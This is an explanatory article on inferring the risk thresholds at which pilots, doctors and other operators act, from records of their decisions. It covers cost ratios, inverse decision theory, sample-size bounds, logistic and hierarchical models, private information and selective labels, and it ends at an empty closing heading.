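# Learning acceptable risk thresholds from observed operator behaviour

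## What is a risk threshold, and why learn it from behaviour?

A risk threshold is the probability of harm at or above which someone acts to avoid the harm. Pilots, ship masters, drivers, satellite analysts and doctors all work with such thresholds, mostly without writing them down. The automated systems that support them need thresholds too, because software that warns of a storm or a collision has to start warning at some level of risk. Designers can take that level from a rule book or infer it from records of what people did when they faced risk. Inferring it is hard because the same action can come from boldness, ignorance of the danger or knowledge that the record lacks.

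A pilot's planned route crosses an area of forecast thunderstorms. The pilot can fly the route as planned or make a detour that uses more fuel and time. Flight-planning software that compares the route with the forecast is a *decision aid*, a system that warns, advises or acts on an estimate of risk to support a human operator. The *operator* is whoever makes the safety decision, here the pilot. The detour is the *protective action*, as braking would be for a driver or treatment for a doctor. If a model puts the probability of harm on the planned route at 2%, that figure is the *risk estimate*. Whether 2% justifies a detour depends on how much extra fuel and time the detour would use and what the storm would do to the aircraft.

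### The threshold as a ratio of costs

Let the detour cost 1 unit, whether or not the storm turns out to be dangerous, and let flying into a dangerous storm cost 100. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Dangerous storm | Harmless storm |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot detours | Hit (cost 1) | False alarm (cost 1) |
| Pilot flies on | Miss (cost 100) | Correct rejection (cost 0) |

If the storm is harmless, the detour wastes 1 unit. If it is dangerous, flying on costs 100 where a detour would have cost 1, so the error costs 99. Write *p* for the probability that the storm is dangerous. The expected loss from detouring needlessly is then (1 − *p*) × 1, and the expected loss from flying on wrongly is *p* × 99. Detouring is the better choice when 99*p* is at least 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is at least 1/100. The same steps with any pair of costs give the general rule, which is to act when

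$$p \ge c = \frac{\text{cost of a needless action}}{\text{cost of a needless action} + \text{cost of a missed hazard}}$$

With costs of 1 and 99, the threshold *c* is 1%. A pilot with these costs should detour at a risk estimate of 2% and fly on at 0.5%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 10 and 990 give the same threshold.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that this reduction works for any four outcome costs, as long as the right decision always has a lower cost than the wrong one. In their running example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The more the doctor fears leaving a heart attack untreated, relative to treating a patient who is not having one, the lower *c* is. The threshold and the cost ratio can each be calculated from the other. If we know the probability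 at which a pilot switches from flying on to detouring, we can therefore work out how many times worse the pilot considers a missed storm than a wasted detour, provided the pilot weighs expected costs.

Medical writers often express the threshold as an exchange rate between errors. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of a possibly malignant tumour, for which a common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery at a 10% probability of malignancy. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine operations on benign tumours for each operation on a malignant one. At a 5% threshold the surgeon accepts up to nineteen, and at 40% up to three for every two. These ratios apply to patients right at the threshold. Patients well above it are more likely to have a malignant tumour, so the surgeon's overall ratio at the 10% threshold will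 be lower than nine to one.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains why only borderline cases matter when setting a threshold. Raising the threshold slightly changes the decision only for people who sit at it. The healthy people among them avoid needless treatment, but the sick go untreated. The best threshold is where this benefit and harm balance. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving needless chemotherapy, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This calculation does not depend on how common the disease is, so the same threshold works for two groups of patients with very different overall risk. Similarly, a pilot can keep the same threshold in calm and stormy seasons.

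All of this requires the probabilities to be calibrated, a condition stated in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025). Calibration means that harm follows in about 1% of the situations to which the model assigns 1%. If harm actually follows in 3% of those situations, an aid with its threshold set at 1% acts as if a missed storm were about 32 times as bad as a needless detour, when the designer meant 99 times. A threshold learned from behaviour has the same error, because the analyst reads it off the model's scale.

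### Caution and the ability to tell storms apart

The names in the table come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on noisy evidence. *Beyond detection rate* lays out a simple version in which the observer has a single quantity of evidence, such as the strength of a radar echo. Dangerous storms tend to give stronger echoes than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The observer picks a level, the *response criterion*, and responds whenever the evidence exceeds it. *Sensitivity* is separate from the criterion. It measures how far apart the two ranges lie for that observer, and so how well the observer can tell a dangerous storm from a harmless one.

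*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the usual measure of sensitivity, which converts the hit rate and the false alarm rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. Suppose one pilot detours around 84% of dangerous storms (hits) and 16% of harmless ones (false alarms), and another around 93% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2. The second pilot is no better at reading storms but needs less evidence before turning away. Changing the payoffs for hits and false alarms can move this criterion without changing sensitivity.

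The response criterion is closely related to the risk threshold, but the criterion is an echo strength and the threshold is a probability of harm. Where dangerous storms are rare, a given echo means less danger, so a pilot who keeps to a 1% threshold needs a stronger echo before detouring. An analyst who saw only the echoes could wrongly conclude that the pilot had become more willing to take risks.

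### What a stated threshold looks like

A *stated threshold* is one that a rule or manual contains, or that operators give when asked. A *revealed threshold* is one that an analyst infers from recorded decisions. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (Kandoria, Kim and Samyal, 2026) uses stated thresholds. In it, engineers at the Texas company SkyGrid describe software that checks flight plans before departure for small aircraft making trips of 15 to 45 minutes. These aircraft may have no pilot on board to react to the weather. The software divides the airspace into grid cells, compares the forecast in each cell with limits that the operator has set, and marks the cell as an advisory, a caution or a warning.

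| Forecast quantity | Advisory | Caution | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, small-aircraft limits | 15 knots | 25 knots | 35 knots |
| Wind, default limits | 20 knots | 35 knots | 50 knots |
| Visibility, small-aircraft limits | 3 miles | 1 mile | 0.5 miles |
| Visibility, default limits | 5 miles | 3 miles | 1 mile |

When an operator supplies no values, the software uses defaults that draw on aviation and meteorological standards. Kandoria and colleagues fitted the small-aircraft defaults to one aircraft profile and call them preliminary. They expect operators to establish their own values through flight tests and manufacturers' guidance.

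None of these numbers is a risk threshold in the sense of the formula. A limit of 35 knots is a value of the weather, and turning it into a probability would take knowledge of how often this aircraft comes to harm in such a wind. The limits also treat each quantity separately. A cell's overall level is that of its worst single quantity, so a forecast of 24 knots with visibility just over a mile remains an advisory, although Kandoria and colleagues themselves point out that strong wind and poor visibility together are far more dangerous than either alone. (The software does group such cells, so that an operator can see where two limits fail at once.)

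Probability enters through the aircraft's arrival time, which is uncertain. In a demonstration over Houston, a simulated flight was due at the end of its first leg after 600 seconds, just as a group of hazards became active. The software found no conflict when it treated the arrival time as exact, but it found one when the engineers allowed for a timing error of 139 seconds. The number of standard deviations of error to allow is a setting. A wider allowance catches less likely encounters, so whoever chooses the setting is in effect choosing a risk threshold.

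### Why look at behaviour instead

A new kind of aircraft may have no settled rule to copy, as the preliminary status of the SkyGrid limits suggests. Where a rule does exist, it is often coarse. *Thunderstorms*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) weather handbook, advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from any thunderstorm that is severe or gives an intense radar echo. It allows smaller distances from weaker echoes but gives no figure, and it makes the decision to enter an area of echoes depend partly on the capabilities of the pilot and the aircraft. *Twenty Miles?*, an article in the aviation magazine *Flying*, notes that for every fully developed storm there are many smaller cells that may or may not grow into one, so it is hard to know what to measure the 20 miles from.

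Pilots also often break the rule. Boyd (2017), in *In-Flight Decision-Making by General Aviation Pilots Operating in Areas of Extreme Thunderstorms*, overlaid the tracked positions of light aircraft on radar images. To allow for timing errors, Boyd counted a breach only when an aircraft came within 10 nautical miles of extreme weather en route, or 14 when landing. Even so, 77 of 112 en-route flights and 42 of 45 landings were too close. These figures do not directly measure pilots' tolerance for risk. Some pilots may have misunderstood how far turbulence reaches from a storm, misread a delayed radar picture or had no weather display, all explanations that Boyd considers. The data also exclude pilots who stayed on the ground after seeing the forecast, so the sample is biased towards bolder pilots.

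The limits that pilots set for themselves are also a poor guide to their behaviour. Many pilots choose personal weather minimums stricter than the legal ones. *An analysis of a pilot's adherence to their personal weather minimums* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 112 instrument-rated pilots flew a simulated landing approach with a passenger on board. The researchers had secretly made the weather too poor for a legal landing. Of these pilots, 96.4% descended below their own stated minimums and 81.5% below the published federal minimum. They may have taken more risk because the flight was simulated, but an aid built on their stated minimums would have misdescribed nearly every pilot in the sample.

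A further problem with asking people for their risk thresholds is that they are bad at putting numbers on risk. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, review evidence that doctors misjudge the risks of individual patients, dislike giving figures, and state thresholds that differ from the ones at which they treat. They instead showed glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure and asked only how likely the specialists would be to recommend treatment. They used a published equation to calculate each patient's five-year risk of glaucoma, and defined a specialist's threshold as the risk at which that specialist was equally likely to recommend treatment or not.

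Across 56 specialists the average threshold was 23%, though the most common values lay between 10% and 20%. The average probably overstates the typical specialist's threshold, because a few very high values pull it up. Three of those came from doctors who never recommended treatment, so Boland and Lehmann assigned them a threshold midway between the risk of the riskiest case and 100%. Earlier thresholds were 15%, based on expert opinion, and 10%, based on a formal decision analysis. The spread between doctors is more interesting than the average, and a single guideline threshold could not have shown it.

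### Three aims that need different evidence

Suppose pilots on some route detour when the estimated risk reaches about 5%, while the cost calculation gives a threshold of 1%. How useful the 5% threshold is depends on what someone wants to use it for.

One reason to learn a threshold is to predict behaviour. An air traffic manager who needs to know how many flights will leave their planned routes on a stormy afternoon can use the 5% threshold and test it on the next stormy afternoon. The reasons behind the threshold hardly matter for this purpose, and the cost formula need not be the best predictor. *How do physicians decide to treat*, a survey of 41 doctors using written cases, found that fewer doctors chose treatment as its benefit shrank relative to its harm, as a threshold model implies. But a model based on anticipated regret fitted their choices slightly better than one based on expected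 utility. *The threshold model revisited* also reports that doctors often act above or below the threshold that expected utility prescribes. In such cases, the observed switching point still predicts behaviour, but it is not a sound basis for inferring a cost ratio.

A designer may want software that warns roughly where experienced pilots would turn away, so that pilots do not learn to ignore it. The designer then needs good predictions, but also has to know whose decisions were recorded, whether those decisions were worth imitating, and whether the pilots had already seen a warning, in which case the 5% partly reflects the older warning system. *Risk Proneness Estimation Method Developed in Relation to the Decision Taker* (Vilisov, 2017) proposed an early version of this matching for operators of rescue robots, who must choose between sending a robot in and gathering more information first.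 The method infers how much weight an operator puts on the worst outcome, so that designers can build the same attitude into decision support. In the one simulated example, the true weight was 0.7 and the method returned a range from 0.5 to 0.7. The method also assumes that the observed decisions were good, which is the assumption most in need of checking in a real record.

An operator can weigh the two errors sensibly but still misjudge the weather. Copying that operator's decisions would also copy the misjudgements. Combining the operator's *c* with a better forecast could avoid them, which Laidlaw and Russell give as a reason for estimating *c*.

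Deciding what risk people *ought* to accept is a different task, which requires evidence about how bad the harm is, who suffers it and what avoiding it would cost. A record of detours contains little of that evidence. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017), a guide from a company that advises industry on safety, treats the numbers in any such standard as the organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine. The pilots' 5% could inform that judgement, though people disagree about whether common practice can justify a risk. Passengers also bear part of the harm, and the flight records include none of their decisions.

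## How is a threshold estimated from a record of yes-or-no decisions?

The cost formula calculates the threshold at which an operator should act from the costs of two errors. An analyst with a record of actions has to work backwards from the actions to the costs. This is *inverse decision theory*, which infers how a person weighs two kinds of error from their decisions under uncertainty. Statisticians and doctors in Houston developed it in the early 2000s because they could estimate how accurate a medical test was but found it hard to quantify the harm of a missed disease or a needless treatment.

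### Working backwards from accepted practice

The Houston group studied screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix. A woman first has a Pap smear. If it is positive, she has a colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, and if that is positive, she has a biopsy. Doctors treat her if the biopsy is also positive. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *USING INVERSE DECISION THEORY TO DETERMINE A C/B RATIO*, assumed that this sequence was the best and asked what costs would make it so. They took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and from a sample of 624 women.

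Each alternative sequence puts a limit on the costs. For example, doctors could skip the biopsy and treat every woman with a positive colposcopy, which would be better if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy. If doctors are right to insist on the biopsy, they must therefore put that loss at 1.4 times the cost or more. Together, such limits leave a range of possible costs, and the group found that the cost–benefit ratio was at least 0.0862. If that ratio is, as usual, the cost of a needless treatment divided by the benefit of a needed one, the threshold *c* is at least 8%.

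The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that accepted practice is optimal, and the group's own papers differ on whether it is. *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) found evidence supporting the standard sequence, but *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) concluded that it was probably not optimal, and that a biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear would be better. If so, costs inferred from the standard sequence may not reflect anyone's real preferences. Davies and colleagues point out that the method is still useful then, because an analyst can work out which costs would justify the practice and ask whether they are reasonable. For example, if a pilot's detours implied that a missed storm was only twice as bad as a wasted detour, the more likely explanation would be a fault in the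 model.

### From four costs to one switching point

Laidlaw and Russell analyse a simpler situation, in which the operator makes a single choice between acting and not acting. Write *C* for a cost, with a first subscript for the decision (1 for acting, 0 for not acting) and a second for the truth (1 for a real hazard, 0 for a harmless situation). The four costs reduce to

$$c=\frac{C_{10}-C_{00}}{(C_{10}-C_{00})+(C_{01}-C_{11})}$$

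With the storm costs, this gives the same 1% as before. The reduction works because the operator can't avoid part of the expected loss. Even a pilot who never made a mistake would have to detour around the dangerous storms. The loss from those detours is the same whatever rule the pilot follows, so it cancels when we compare rules.

The best rule is still to act when the risk *p* is at least *c*, so every recorded decision gives a bound on *c*. If a pilot detours at a risk of *p*, then *c* is at most *p*, and if the pilot flies on, *c* is above *p*.

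Suppose a pilot flew on at risks of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.8%, and detoured at 1.2%, 3% and 10%. The pilot's threshold *c* lies between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the other four decisions do not narrow that range. The weight of a miss relative to a needless action is (1 − *c*)/*c*, which is 0.992/0.008 = 124 at 0.8% and 0.988/0.012 ≈ 82 at 1.2%. The pilot therefore treats a missed storm as between about 82 and 124 times as bad as a wasted detour.

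### Why borderline cases carry the information

Laidlaw and Russell use the example of quarantine to show that an analyst can learn more about preferences from uncertain decisions than from clear ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who had a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, whether they put public health or freedom of movement first. But if the traveller had some symptoms and no test result, people with these different priorities might disagree.

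If every case has a risk of either 0 or 100%, the analyst learns only that *c* lies somewhere between them. Even a million flights in clear skies, for example, would not help to locate a pilot's threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that when all the risks are this extreme, for any method there is a value of *c* that it misses by almost 25 percentage points at least half the time, however long the record.

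Those flights would be easy to predict, so good predictions do not show that an estimate of *c* is right. Any threshold between 0.8% and 1.2% reproduces all six of the pilot's decisions above. It would also predict decisions well on a new route where risks seldom fall in that range. On a route where they often do, an aid set at 0.8% would recommend many detours that an aid set at 1.2% would not.

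### How many decisions are enough

Suppose the analyst wants an estimate within ε of *c* with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough for the record to contain one case with a risk between *c* and *c* + ε and another with a risk between *c* − ε and *c*. The operator acts in the riskier case but not in the safer one, so the estimate must lie between their risks.

Let $p_c$ be the density of cases near the threshold, so that a case falls in each of these two bands with a probability of at least $p_c\varepsilon$. The chance that all *m* recorded cases miss the upper band is then at most $(1-p_c\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-m p_c\varepsilon}$. The same limit applies to the lower band. If each chance is at most δ/2, the chance of missing either band is at most δ. Solving for *m* gives the result that Laidlaw and Russell prove:

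$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

A density of $p_c$ = 2 means that about 2% of cases fall in each percentage point of risk near the threshold. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3.69/0.02, or about 185 decisions.

Whether an error of one percentage point is small depends on the threshold. For a doctor whose true threshold is 10%, the cost ratio could still be anywhere from about 8 to 10. For a pilot whose threshold is 1%, the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 2%, so a missed storm could be anything from 49 times as bad as a wasted detour to infinitely worse. Cutting the error to 0.2 points at the same density takes about 923 decisions. The error depends on how many cases are close to the threshold. For 95% confidence, the record must be long enough to contain about 3.7 cases in each band on average.

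Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. With the same numbers, their lower limit is about 14 decisions, so a better method might need fewer than 185. But halving the error would still take about twice as many decisions.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that the operator minimises expected loss without error, and that the analyst knows the probability of harm in each case. Laidlaw and Russell concede that the last condition rarely holds in practice. It can fail because the operator has information the analyst lacks or because the risk estimate is wrong.

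### Operators who ignore part of the evidence

Real operators do not use all the evidence in front of them, so their decisions may not be optimal. Laidlaw and Russell show that the threshold cannot be identified by assuming only that the decisions are close to optimal. Wrong decisions near the threshold do little harm, so an operator could switch at somewhat the wrong risk and still be nearly optimal. Two operators with different values of *c* could then make identical decisions, and no amount of data would tell them apart.

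They propose instead that the operator ignores some of the evidence but makes the best possible use of the rest. Suppose a pilot looks at the strength of a storm's radar echo but ignores whether the storm is growing, and suppose growing and shrinking storms are equally common.

| Echo | Risk if growing | Risk if shrinking | Average risk | Pilot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3% | 0.2% | 1.6% | Detours |
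| Weak | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | Flies on |

An analyst who used the full risks would see a pilot who detoured at 0.2% and flew on at 1%, which no single threshold can explain. With the average risks, which are the best estimates possible from the echo alone, the decisions are consistent and *c* lies between 0.55% and 1.6%. The sample-size formula still applies, with $p_c$ now the density of these average risks. This method requires the analyst to know what the pilot ignores, and the pilot to know how dangerous strong and weak echoes are on average. It also requires that no change in *c* adds some detours while removing others.

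Often the analyst does not know what the operator ignores. An emergency doctor might rely on blood pressure and heart rate alone, or might also read the electrocardiogram. Laidlaw and Russell have the analyst search a family of possibilities for a combination of evidence and *c* that reproduces every decision. This takes more data. The number of decisions needed now grows with 1/ε², so halving the error can take four times as many. It also grows with the variety of rules the operator might be following.

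The estimate also depends on the assumption that no rule based on one set of evidence happens to match a rule based on another set at the operator's own value of *c* while differing from it at other values. Otherwise the analyst could not tell which evidence the operator was using, and might get *c* wrong. This assumption would be hard to check in a real record, so where interviews can establish what operators look at, it is safer to settle that before estimating *c*.

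### Operators who are inconsistent

So far, an operator who meets the same situation twice makes the same decision twice. In a real record a pilot may fly on at 1.5% one week and detour at 0.9% the next, and no value of *c* satisfies both bounds. The usual remedy is a logistic model, in which the probability of acting rises smoothly with the risk:

$$P(\text{act})=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\operatorname{logit} p-\operatorname{logit} c]\big)$$

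Here logit *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of harm, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns the result back into a probability. When the risk equals *c*, the operator is equally likely to act or not. The number β measures consistency. For a pilot with a threshold of 1%, the model gives these chances of a detour:

| Risk | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 20% | 3% |
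| 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% | 80% | 97% |
| 5% | 84% | 96% | over 99% |

A very large β brings back the sharp cut-off, and when β is zero, the pilot's detours don't depend on the estimated risk.

The log odds follow from the costs, because the quantity in square brackets is the logarithm of the ratio of the expected loss from not acting to the expected loss from acting. At a risk of 2%, with costs of 99 and 1, flying on has an expected loss of 1.98 and detouring has one of 0.98, a ratio of about 2. A pilot with a β of 1 then detours with odds of about 2 to 1, and a pilot with a β of 2 with odds of about 4 to 1.

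An analyst fits the model by regressing the decisions on logit *p*. The slope is β, and logit *c* is minus the intercept divided by the slope. For example, an intercept of 9.2 and a slope of 2 give −4.6 for logit *c*, which is a threshold of 1%. The division becomes unstable when the slope is close to zero, as it should, because someone who does not respond to risk has no threshold.

Boland and Lehmann used a related model for their glaucoma specialists. They grouped the answers into "no", "unsure" and "yes", so that doctors could express doubt, and fitted a separate regression on the calculated risk for each doctor. They excluded two doctors who treated everyone with an eye pressure above 21 mmHg. Those doctors were following a pressure rule, which a fitted risk threshold would have misdescribed. For the remaining doctors the fit was modest, with an average R² of 0.40, where 1 is perfect.

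A low β or a poor fit is hard to interpret. Laidlaw and Russell object that noisy-choice models treat mistakes as random when many are systematic. A doctor does not decide at random to leave an obvious heart attack untreated. The pilot who ignores storm growth is consistent, but a logistic model fitted to the full risks would make that pilot look erratic. Surprising decisions are therefore worth checking for a common feature before they are attributed to noise.

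### When there is a third option

A yes-or-no record can also fail to show when an operator chose to gather more information. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the therapeutic threshold in medicine splits in two when a test is available. A doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

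The thresholds for testing and treatment can be far apart. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians who judged written cases had a testing threshold of 23.7% and a treatment threshold of 62.8%. If a record showed only who received treatment, an analyst would find a single switching point that depended partly on the test results. The same problem arises when a pilot asks for a newer radar picture before deciding. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, extend the inference to such cases by estimating how much operators value information and speed as well as accuracy.

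### Pooling operators

Few operators make hundreds of borderline decisions, so an analyst will want to combine their records, but merging them as if they came from one operator is a mistake. Suppose one pilot always detours once the risk reaches 0.5%, and another once it reaches 2%. At risks between those two levels, half of their combined decisions are detours. A single logistic curve fitted to all their decisions would describe a rather inconsistent pilot with a threshold of about 1%, which is wrong for both of them.

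A *hierarchical* model avoids this by giving each operator a separate threshold and assuming that the thresholds follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. The analyst estimates the centre and width of the curve from everyone's decisions together. Each operator's estimate then moves towards the centre, and it moves further if that operator's own record is thin. If τ is the standard deviation of thresholds between operators and *s* is the standard error of one operator's own estimate, that estimate receives a weight of roughly

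$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Suppose the typical threshold in a group of pilots is 1%, τ is 0.5, and the estimate from one pilot's own decisions is 4%. With few decisions and a standard error of 1, the weight on the pilot's own estimate is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 1.3%. With many decisions and a standard error of 0.2, the weight rises to 0.86 and the pooled estimate to 3.3%.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) applies this idea to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. In its model, an officer searches a driver when the probability of finding contraband passes a threshold, which can differ by department and by the driver's race. Some departments rarely stop drivers of one race, and pooling lets the analyst use data from other departments to help estimate those thresholds.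 The computation was once so slow that analysts had to divide national data by state. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) presents a version more than 75 times faster, which was fitted to 22 million stops in 30 minutes.

The gain in accuracy is clear in simulations, where the true thresholds are known. *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation of motor-evoked potential recruitment curves* (2024) compares a pooled method with three unpooled ones on simulated nerve-stimulation data, where the threshold is the intensity at which a muscle starts to respond. Only the pooled method became more accurate for each participant as the number of participants grew. The data represent muscle responses rather than decisions, but the statistical problem of finding many switching points from sparse data is much the same.

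Pooling can also mislead. If cargo pilots' thresholds cluster around 3% and passenger pilots' around 0.5%, a single bell curve pulls the estimates for both groups towards a middle value that no pilot holds, so the model needs a separate centre for each group. Pooling is more helpful for operators who never act, such as the three glaucoma specialists who recommended no treatment. Boland and Lehmann had to assign them a threshold. A hierarchical model would need only the fact that their thresholds lay above nearly every risk they saw, and would estimate how far above from the other doctors' decisions.

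### Reporting the uncertainty

*Inverse optimisation* is the wider field of inferring goals from choices among many options, such as choosing a route by weighing fuel against time and exposure to storms. Its methods have mostly returned a single best estimate. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) look for the goal under which the observed choices are closest to optimal. They guard against noisy data and imperfect decision makers by optimising for the worst case among data sets similar to the one observed. This improves predictions, but it doesn't tell a designer how far off the estimated goal might be.

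In *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) estimate a distribution of plausible goals. Their algorithms start from a guess, repeatedly try small changes, and tend to keep those that make the recorded choices more probable. The values visited show which goals fit the data and how well. Chan and colleagues use these values to construct a *credible region*, which contains the true goal with a stated probability if the model is right.

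The analyst has to say where the inconsistency comes from. Chan and colleagues distinguish noise in the decision, where an operator has a fixed goal but carries it out or records it imperfectly, from noise in the goal itself, which shifts a little from one decision to the next. The logistic model describes shifting goals, because it is exactly what results if a pilot's threshold varies from day to day around *c* according to a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Such a pilot would almost never fly on at a risk of 30%, but one who sometimes overlooks the forecast would. Clear-cut cases therefore show how often operators slip, although they do not help to locate *c*. A model that leaves slips out will underestimate β.

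In 100 simulated repetitions of each experiment, the 95% regions of Chan and colleagues contained the true goal between 93% and 99% of the time. The regions shrank with more data. In one set of problems with 20 unknown weights, the typical angle between the estimated and plausible goals fell from about 43 degrees with 50 decisions to about 3 degrees with 1,000. The regions shrank most slowly at first in problems where many different goals led to the same choice, as happens when an analyst sees only yes-or-no decisions. The simulated data came from the same model that the analysts then fitted. If the model is wrong for real operators, the regions will be too small, and a longer record will not fix that.

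It makes sense to calculate a threshold's interval on the log-odds scale and then convert its ends to probabilities. An interval from 0.5% to 2% means that the operator weighs a miss between 49 and 199 times as heavily as a needless action. Intervals are especially important when comparing groups. In the influenza study, the testing threshold was 24.3% for primary care clinicians (interval 21.7% to 26.5%) and 16.3% for others (13.3% to 24.3%). The intervals overlapped, and the apparent difference in caution was not statistically significant.

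Uncertainty about the average threshold is also different from variation between operators. The curve that Boland and Lehmann fitted to their 56 specialists has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With that many specialists, the average is known to within roughly 3 points either way, but an individual doctor's threshold could easily be 12 points from it. A designer who set an aid at the average and quoted only the 3-point range would greatly overstate how well the aid suited any particular doctor.

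## Can a cautious operator be told apart from a differently informed one?

An interval for a threshold allows for a short record and inconsistent decisions, but it still assumes that the operator and the analyst saw the same risk. Suppose the analyst's model gives a large group of flights a risk of 2%. The risk is really 3.5% in the half where the storm is growing and 0.5% in the other half. The pilot can see which storms are growing, but the record doesn't include this. With a threshold of 3%, the pilot detours around only the growing storms.

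The analyst sees the pilot detour in half of the 2% cases. The cut-off estimate places the threshold where the pilot is equally likely to detour or not, so the analyst infers a threshold of 2%. That would mean the pilot considers a missed storm 49 times as bad as a wasted detour, but the true figure is about 32.

What the pilot saw is *private information*, meaning anything the operator knew at the time that the record does not contain. Here it makes the pilot look too cautious, as an unrecorded warning would, but private information can also have the opposite effect. Suppose one in ten of the 2% cases has a risk of 11% and the rest have a risk of 1%. A pilot who can tell them apart and has a threshold of 1.5% will detour in only a tenth of these cases, and the analyst will estimate a threshold well above 2%.

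Skill matters as well. In the original example, a pilot might judge whether a storm is growing but get it wrong one time in five. The storms that look as if they are growing then have an average risk of 2.9%, and the others 1.1%. Several different pilots would detour in half of the 2% cases:

| What the pilot can tell | Thresholds that fit | Harm on flights that went on |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which storms are growing | 0.5% to 3.5% | 0.5% |
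| Which are growing, with one error in five | 1.1% to 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Nothing beyond the analyst's 2% | 2%, with the choice left to chance | 2% |

The last column shows that if 1,000 of these flights went on, we would expect harm on about 5, 11 or 20 of them, depending on the pilot. We can therefore use outcomes to infer how much the pilot knew. They are much less useful for inferring the pilot's threshold, because a well-informed pilot makes the same decisions and has the same outcomes whether the threshold is 1% or 3%.

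### Do operators really know more than the record?

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, separates two things that a judge may respond to and a database leaves out: useful information, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, and noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Information improves the decisions and noise makes them worse, but both make decisions less predictable from the recorded risk and so lower the consistency parameter β in a logistic model.

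Emergency medicine provides evidence that the information is real. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied patients who arrived at hospital with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whether to admit them, and a standard risk score with nine inputs was available. Among patients with the same score, those whom doctors admitted were usually more likely to have a bad outcome. This held just above and just below the score at which guidelines recommend admission, where an analyst would look for a threshold.

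A doctor could achieve that by making better use of the nine inputs than the score does, so Alur and colleagues also compared patients whose nine inputs were identical. They again found signs that doctors had information beyond those inputs. But 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, so the evidence about any particular kind of patient is weak. An analyst who ignores private information would misread some well-founded admissions as caution.

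### Wrong estimates and missing alternatives

Errors in the analyst's risk model can shift the inferred threshold even when the pilot has no special knowledge of storms. Suppose a pilot judges risk correctly and has a threshold of 1%, and the log odds of harm on the pilot's flights follow a bell curve centred on a risk of 0.1%. If random error accounts for a fifth of the variation in the model's log odds, the pilot will detour on half of the flights that the model rates at about 1.8%. The pilot looks bolder than they are because many flights rated at 1% are ordinary flights whose risk the model has overestimated, and the pilot does not detour on those.

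The pilot's estimate can also be wrong. A pilot with a threshold of 1% who thinks every storm is half as dangerous as it is will detour only when the true risk reaches 2%. This pilot makes the same decisions as one who judges storms correctly and has a threshold of 2%. The difference matters to a designer because better forecasts would change the first pilot's behaviour but not the second's.

Sometimes the operator had no real choice. If traffic or a lack of fuel rules out a detour on 60% of flights, the pilot will detour on at most 40%, even in obvious danger. The fitted curve may then put the threshold above every risk in the record. When a detour is possible but unusually long, the threshold itself rises. If the detour costs 3 units instead of 1 and a dangerous storm still costs 100, the cost formula gives a threshold of 3% instead of 1%. An analyst should therefore leave out cases without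 an alternative and compare cases in which the alternative cost about the same.

### Outcomes that appear only when nobody acted

Outcomes would help with most of these problems, but they are often missing for the cases in which the operator acted. This is called the *selective labels* problem. If a pilot detours, nobody learns what the storm would have done to the aircraft, and if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court. In some records, the outcomes are instead missing for the cases in which the operator did not act. For example, when doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack, the result is known only for the patients they tested.

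Selective labels can distort the risk estimate before the analyst infers the threshold. In the example of the 2% flights, suppose the analyst trains a risk model only on flights that continued without a detour. The pilot avoided the growing storms, so harm followed on only 0.5% of the flights in the training data, and the model assigns that risk to the whole group. Because the pilot detours half the time at this estimated risk, the analyst concludes that the pilot treats a missed storm as 199 times as bad as a wasted detour. A pilot who is better at spotting danger will therefore seem more cautious.

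### What the actions alone allow

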